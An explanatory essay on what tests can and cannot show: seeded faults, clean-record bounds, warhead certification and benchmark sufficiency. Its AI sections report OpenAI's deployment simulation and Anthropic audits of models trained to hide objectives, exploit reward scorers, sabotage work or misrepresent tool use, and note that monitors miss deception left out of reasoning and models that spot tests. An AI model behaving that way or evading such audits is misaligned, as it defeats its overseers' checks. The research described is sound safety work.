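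A more serious problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because the person planting them can only use the kinds of mistake they have thought of. If the testers find real faults only half as often as planted ones, the program started with 80 real faults and 50 remain. Planting more faults would not reveal this difference.

Having two people test the program separately avoids the need to plant faults. Suppose the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second tester found 60% of the first tester's faults, so the second tester's 24 should be about 60% of the total, which again makes the total about 40. But this assumes that the two testers' chances of finding a fault are unrelated. If both find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

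Airport security officials test checkpoints with people instead of software faults. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The full results were secret, so outsiders could not judge how hard the items were to find. The investigators may also have known more about the screening than a real attacker would, which would have made the test harder than a real attack. But even if screeners were ten times as likely to catch an ordinary smuggler, more than half would still get through. Nobody could have learned this from the lack of successful attacks in the years before, because so few people were trying.

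Another way to make the known defects harder to detect is to collect ones that the test has already missed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, do this for AI systems that write an answer, score it, revise it and eventually release it. They compare each new score with those of earlier wrong answers that scored well. Passing 80% of the visible tests is weak evidence that a program is correct if many faulty programs did too.

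Cho and Sun's method also deals with repeated attempts. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of a misleadingly good score each time, a system that stops at the first good score will release a wrong answer within 20 attempts about 64% of the time. Cho and Sun combine the evidence from every attempt into a running total and release an answer only when the total reaches 20. On a task that the system can't solve, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how many attempts the system makes. In a trial on coding problems, this reduced the number of wrong programs released too early. The guarantee depends on new failures scoring no better than the collected ones, and a new kind of failure might score better.

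### What a clean record can show

Often there are no known defects to try, only a record of trials in which nothing went wrong. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, the upper 95% bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

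The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper 95% bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 30 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be nearly one in ten, and after 3,000 it could still be one in a thousand. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

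When a failure would cause a large loss, it takes a very long record to show that the risk is acceptably low. The rough calculation for the *Deepwater Horizon* put the acceptable chance of a blowout at 1 in 13,000, and it would take about 39,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound that low. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. That record was consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight. Even that bound assumed that the next launch would be just like the others, but it was much colder.

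Systematic error makes the bound meaningless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test passes everything. Then a clean record has at least a 10% chance of occurring, however many items are defective. No failure rate makes the record less than 5% likely, so even a million trials can't give an upper bound below 100%. The formula also fails if the trials are not independent. Running an AI model 100 times on each of 30 questions gives 3,000 results, but if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the question, the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

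### Forecasts locked in advance

A test can also produce a forecast that somebody later compares with what happened. The comparison comes too late for the decision the forecast informed, but it shows how far to trust the next forecast. It is convincing only if the forecasters can't change their predictions after seeing the outcome.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the misbehaviour of a new model. The method, called Deployment Simulation, works like this:

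1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An AI grader looks for known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as lying about the use of a tool. A separate audit looks for new kinds.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the actual rate.

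The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Because the conversations came from real users, the new model had few clues that it was in a test, which greatly reduces the problem of evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

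When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing method, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 (54%). GPT-5.4 was the only model whose outcomes the researchers had not seen when they made their forecasts, and it accounted for just four of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all four and the older method in two, which is encouraging, but four cases are very few. Three of the older method's six mistakes occurred because its score for extremist content stayed at zero for every model.

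The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. These final forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which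 a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can probably reduce.

A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method can also miss new kinds of failure, because the sample contains only what people asked of an older model. If the new model can do something the older one couldn't, users will ask for things that are not in the sample. The graders also often rely on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss deception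 by a model that left its intentions out of that reasoning.

These gaps matter most for irreversible decisions. The simulation works well for estimating how often a hosted chatbot will give bad answers, which the developer can correct later. It is much less informative about a single disastrous action, or about what strangers will do with published weights.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

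AI researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

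That was one flaw in one model, so it could not show how often audits succeed. Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4 the same year. They later wrote in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that one of two major challenges was validation, or knowing whether an audit has caught everything.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide a larger sample. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's staff, and the models were also trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model repeatedly and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write many opening passages for the audited model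 to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool helped by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which type a real flaw would resemble, so these figures don't reliably estimate how often a developer's own audit would succeed. A stronger auditor with more time might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make their planted flaws easier to find than flaws that emerge on their own.

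Planting a flaw can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 qualified. Anyone who counts a missed flaw against an auditor should therefore first confirm that the model has the flaw.

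In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

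The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this was lost when it averaged thousands of conversations. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An organisation that judges a model by its average score could miss similar evidence.

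By the formula for a clean record, a test that catches three saboteurs out of three could still have a miss rate of up to 63%. The researchers also had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about models that would. METR (2026) raised a similar doubt about a real audit in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the audit had missed. In one respect, that misbehaviour is better evidence of an audit's reliability than planted flaws are, because nobody designed it.

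### Certifying warheads without exploding them

Sometimes nobody can run the full test on any item. The United States stopped testing nuclear warheads by exploding them in 1992, but the directors of its three nuclear weapons laboratories must still report every year whether the warheads are safe and reliable. They rely on computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, warheads that technicians take apart to check for ageing, and the records of about a thousand earlier explosions.

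The laboratories combine this evidence using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each step in a warhead's operation, scientists identify what has to happen for the next step to succeed. For example, the first stage of a modern warhead must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, *M*, is the difference between the energy they expect and the minimum required. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off those two estimates could be. If *M*/*U* is comfortably above 1, the step should work even if the estimates are off.

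Suppose, with invented figures, that the first stage should release 10 units of energy and the second needs 7. The margin is 3, and if the uncertainty is 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If ageing reduced the expected energy to 8, the margin would fall to 1 and the ratio to 0.67. The laboratories could then try to increase the margin, perhaps by replacing a part, or reduce the uncertainty through further experiments.

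The ratio of margin to uncertainty depends heavily on how the uncertainties are combined. Suppose two sources of error could each contribute 1 unit, and the margin is 1.7. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4, and the ratio is 1.2. If both come from the same mistaken assumption, the errors add up to 2, and the ratio falls to 0.85.

In 2009, a committee of the National Research council, part of the US National Academies, published an assessment of the method. The committee called the framework sound and valuable, and encouraged the laboratories to keep using it. But it found that the laboratories applied the method in different ways, and wanted them to do more to quantify their uncertainties and document the expert judgements behind those uncertainties.

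The method can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of, because nobody has estimated a margin or an uncertainty for it. The simulations are also partly fitted to the old test results, so they are most trustworthy for warheads that have changed little since those tests. The approach is more defensible than a single calculation because Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts, can review each other's work. The directors must also say each year whether they need a nuclear test to settle a question, so a certificate lasts only until the next assessment.

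### When a good score leaves the decision open

A test may be accurate and still not measure what the decision depends on. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, describe a way to check. Their method takes past cases in which both the test results and the right decision are known, and groups those with identical results. If every case in a group calls for the same decision, the results are enough to make that decision. If the cases in a group call for different decisions, no further analysis of the same results can separate them, and someone has to measure something else.

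Mansouri and Arai tried this on Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemicals. They used seven of the tests as the evidence and assumed the decision depended on another, which detects a cell's response to damage. Mixed groups contained 97.9% of the chemicals.

This standard is very strict, because a single exception makes a whole group mixed. Following the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of chemicals. Mansouri and Arai compared this with a more cautious rule, which relied on the seven results only when at least 50 earlier chemicals shared them and all had the same outcome, and otherwise used the missing test. Errors fell to 0.027%. Most of that improvement came from the extra test, since the rule settled fewer than 1% of cases without it.

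Whether extra data is worth buying depends on the loss from a mistake. For Tox21, the cautious rule was cheaper overall if an extra test cost less than about 1.2% of the loss from a wrong decision. In a second study, the evidence was a prediction of one property of a material, but the decision depended on a different property. Following the majority was wrong 20.3% of the time, so an extra measurement was worth buying for up to about 21% of the loss from a mistake. The loss from an irreversible decision may be thousands of times the price of a test, in which case even a 1% error rate justifies buying more data.

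The choice of additional data also matters. In another trial on materials, adding one measurement settled 72% of new cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54% of all cases. An alternative that closely resembled the existing evidence settled only 15% and produced more errors. The better measurement was almost a direct measure of the property that the decision depended on, so its success is unsurprising, but people often collect more of the kind of evidence they already have.

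An AI model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test can both score perfectly, so they belong in the same mixed group. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as their internal activity or their replies in simulated real use. Measuring the test's reliability requires past cases where somebody eventually learned the right decision, and there are none for the first decision of its kind.
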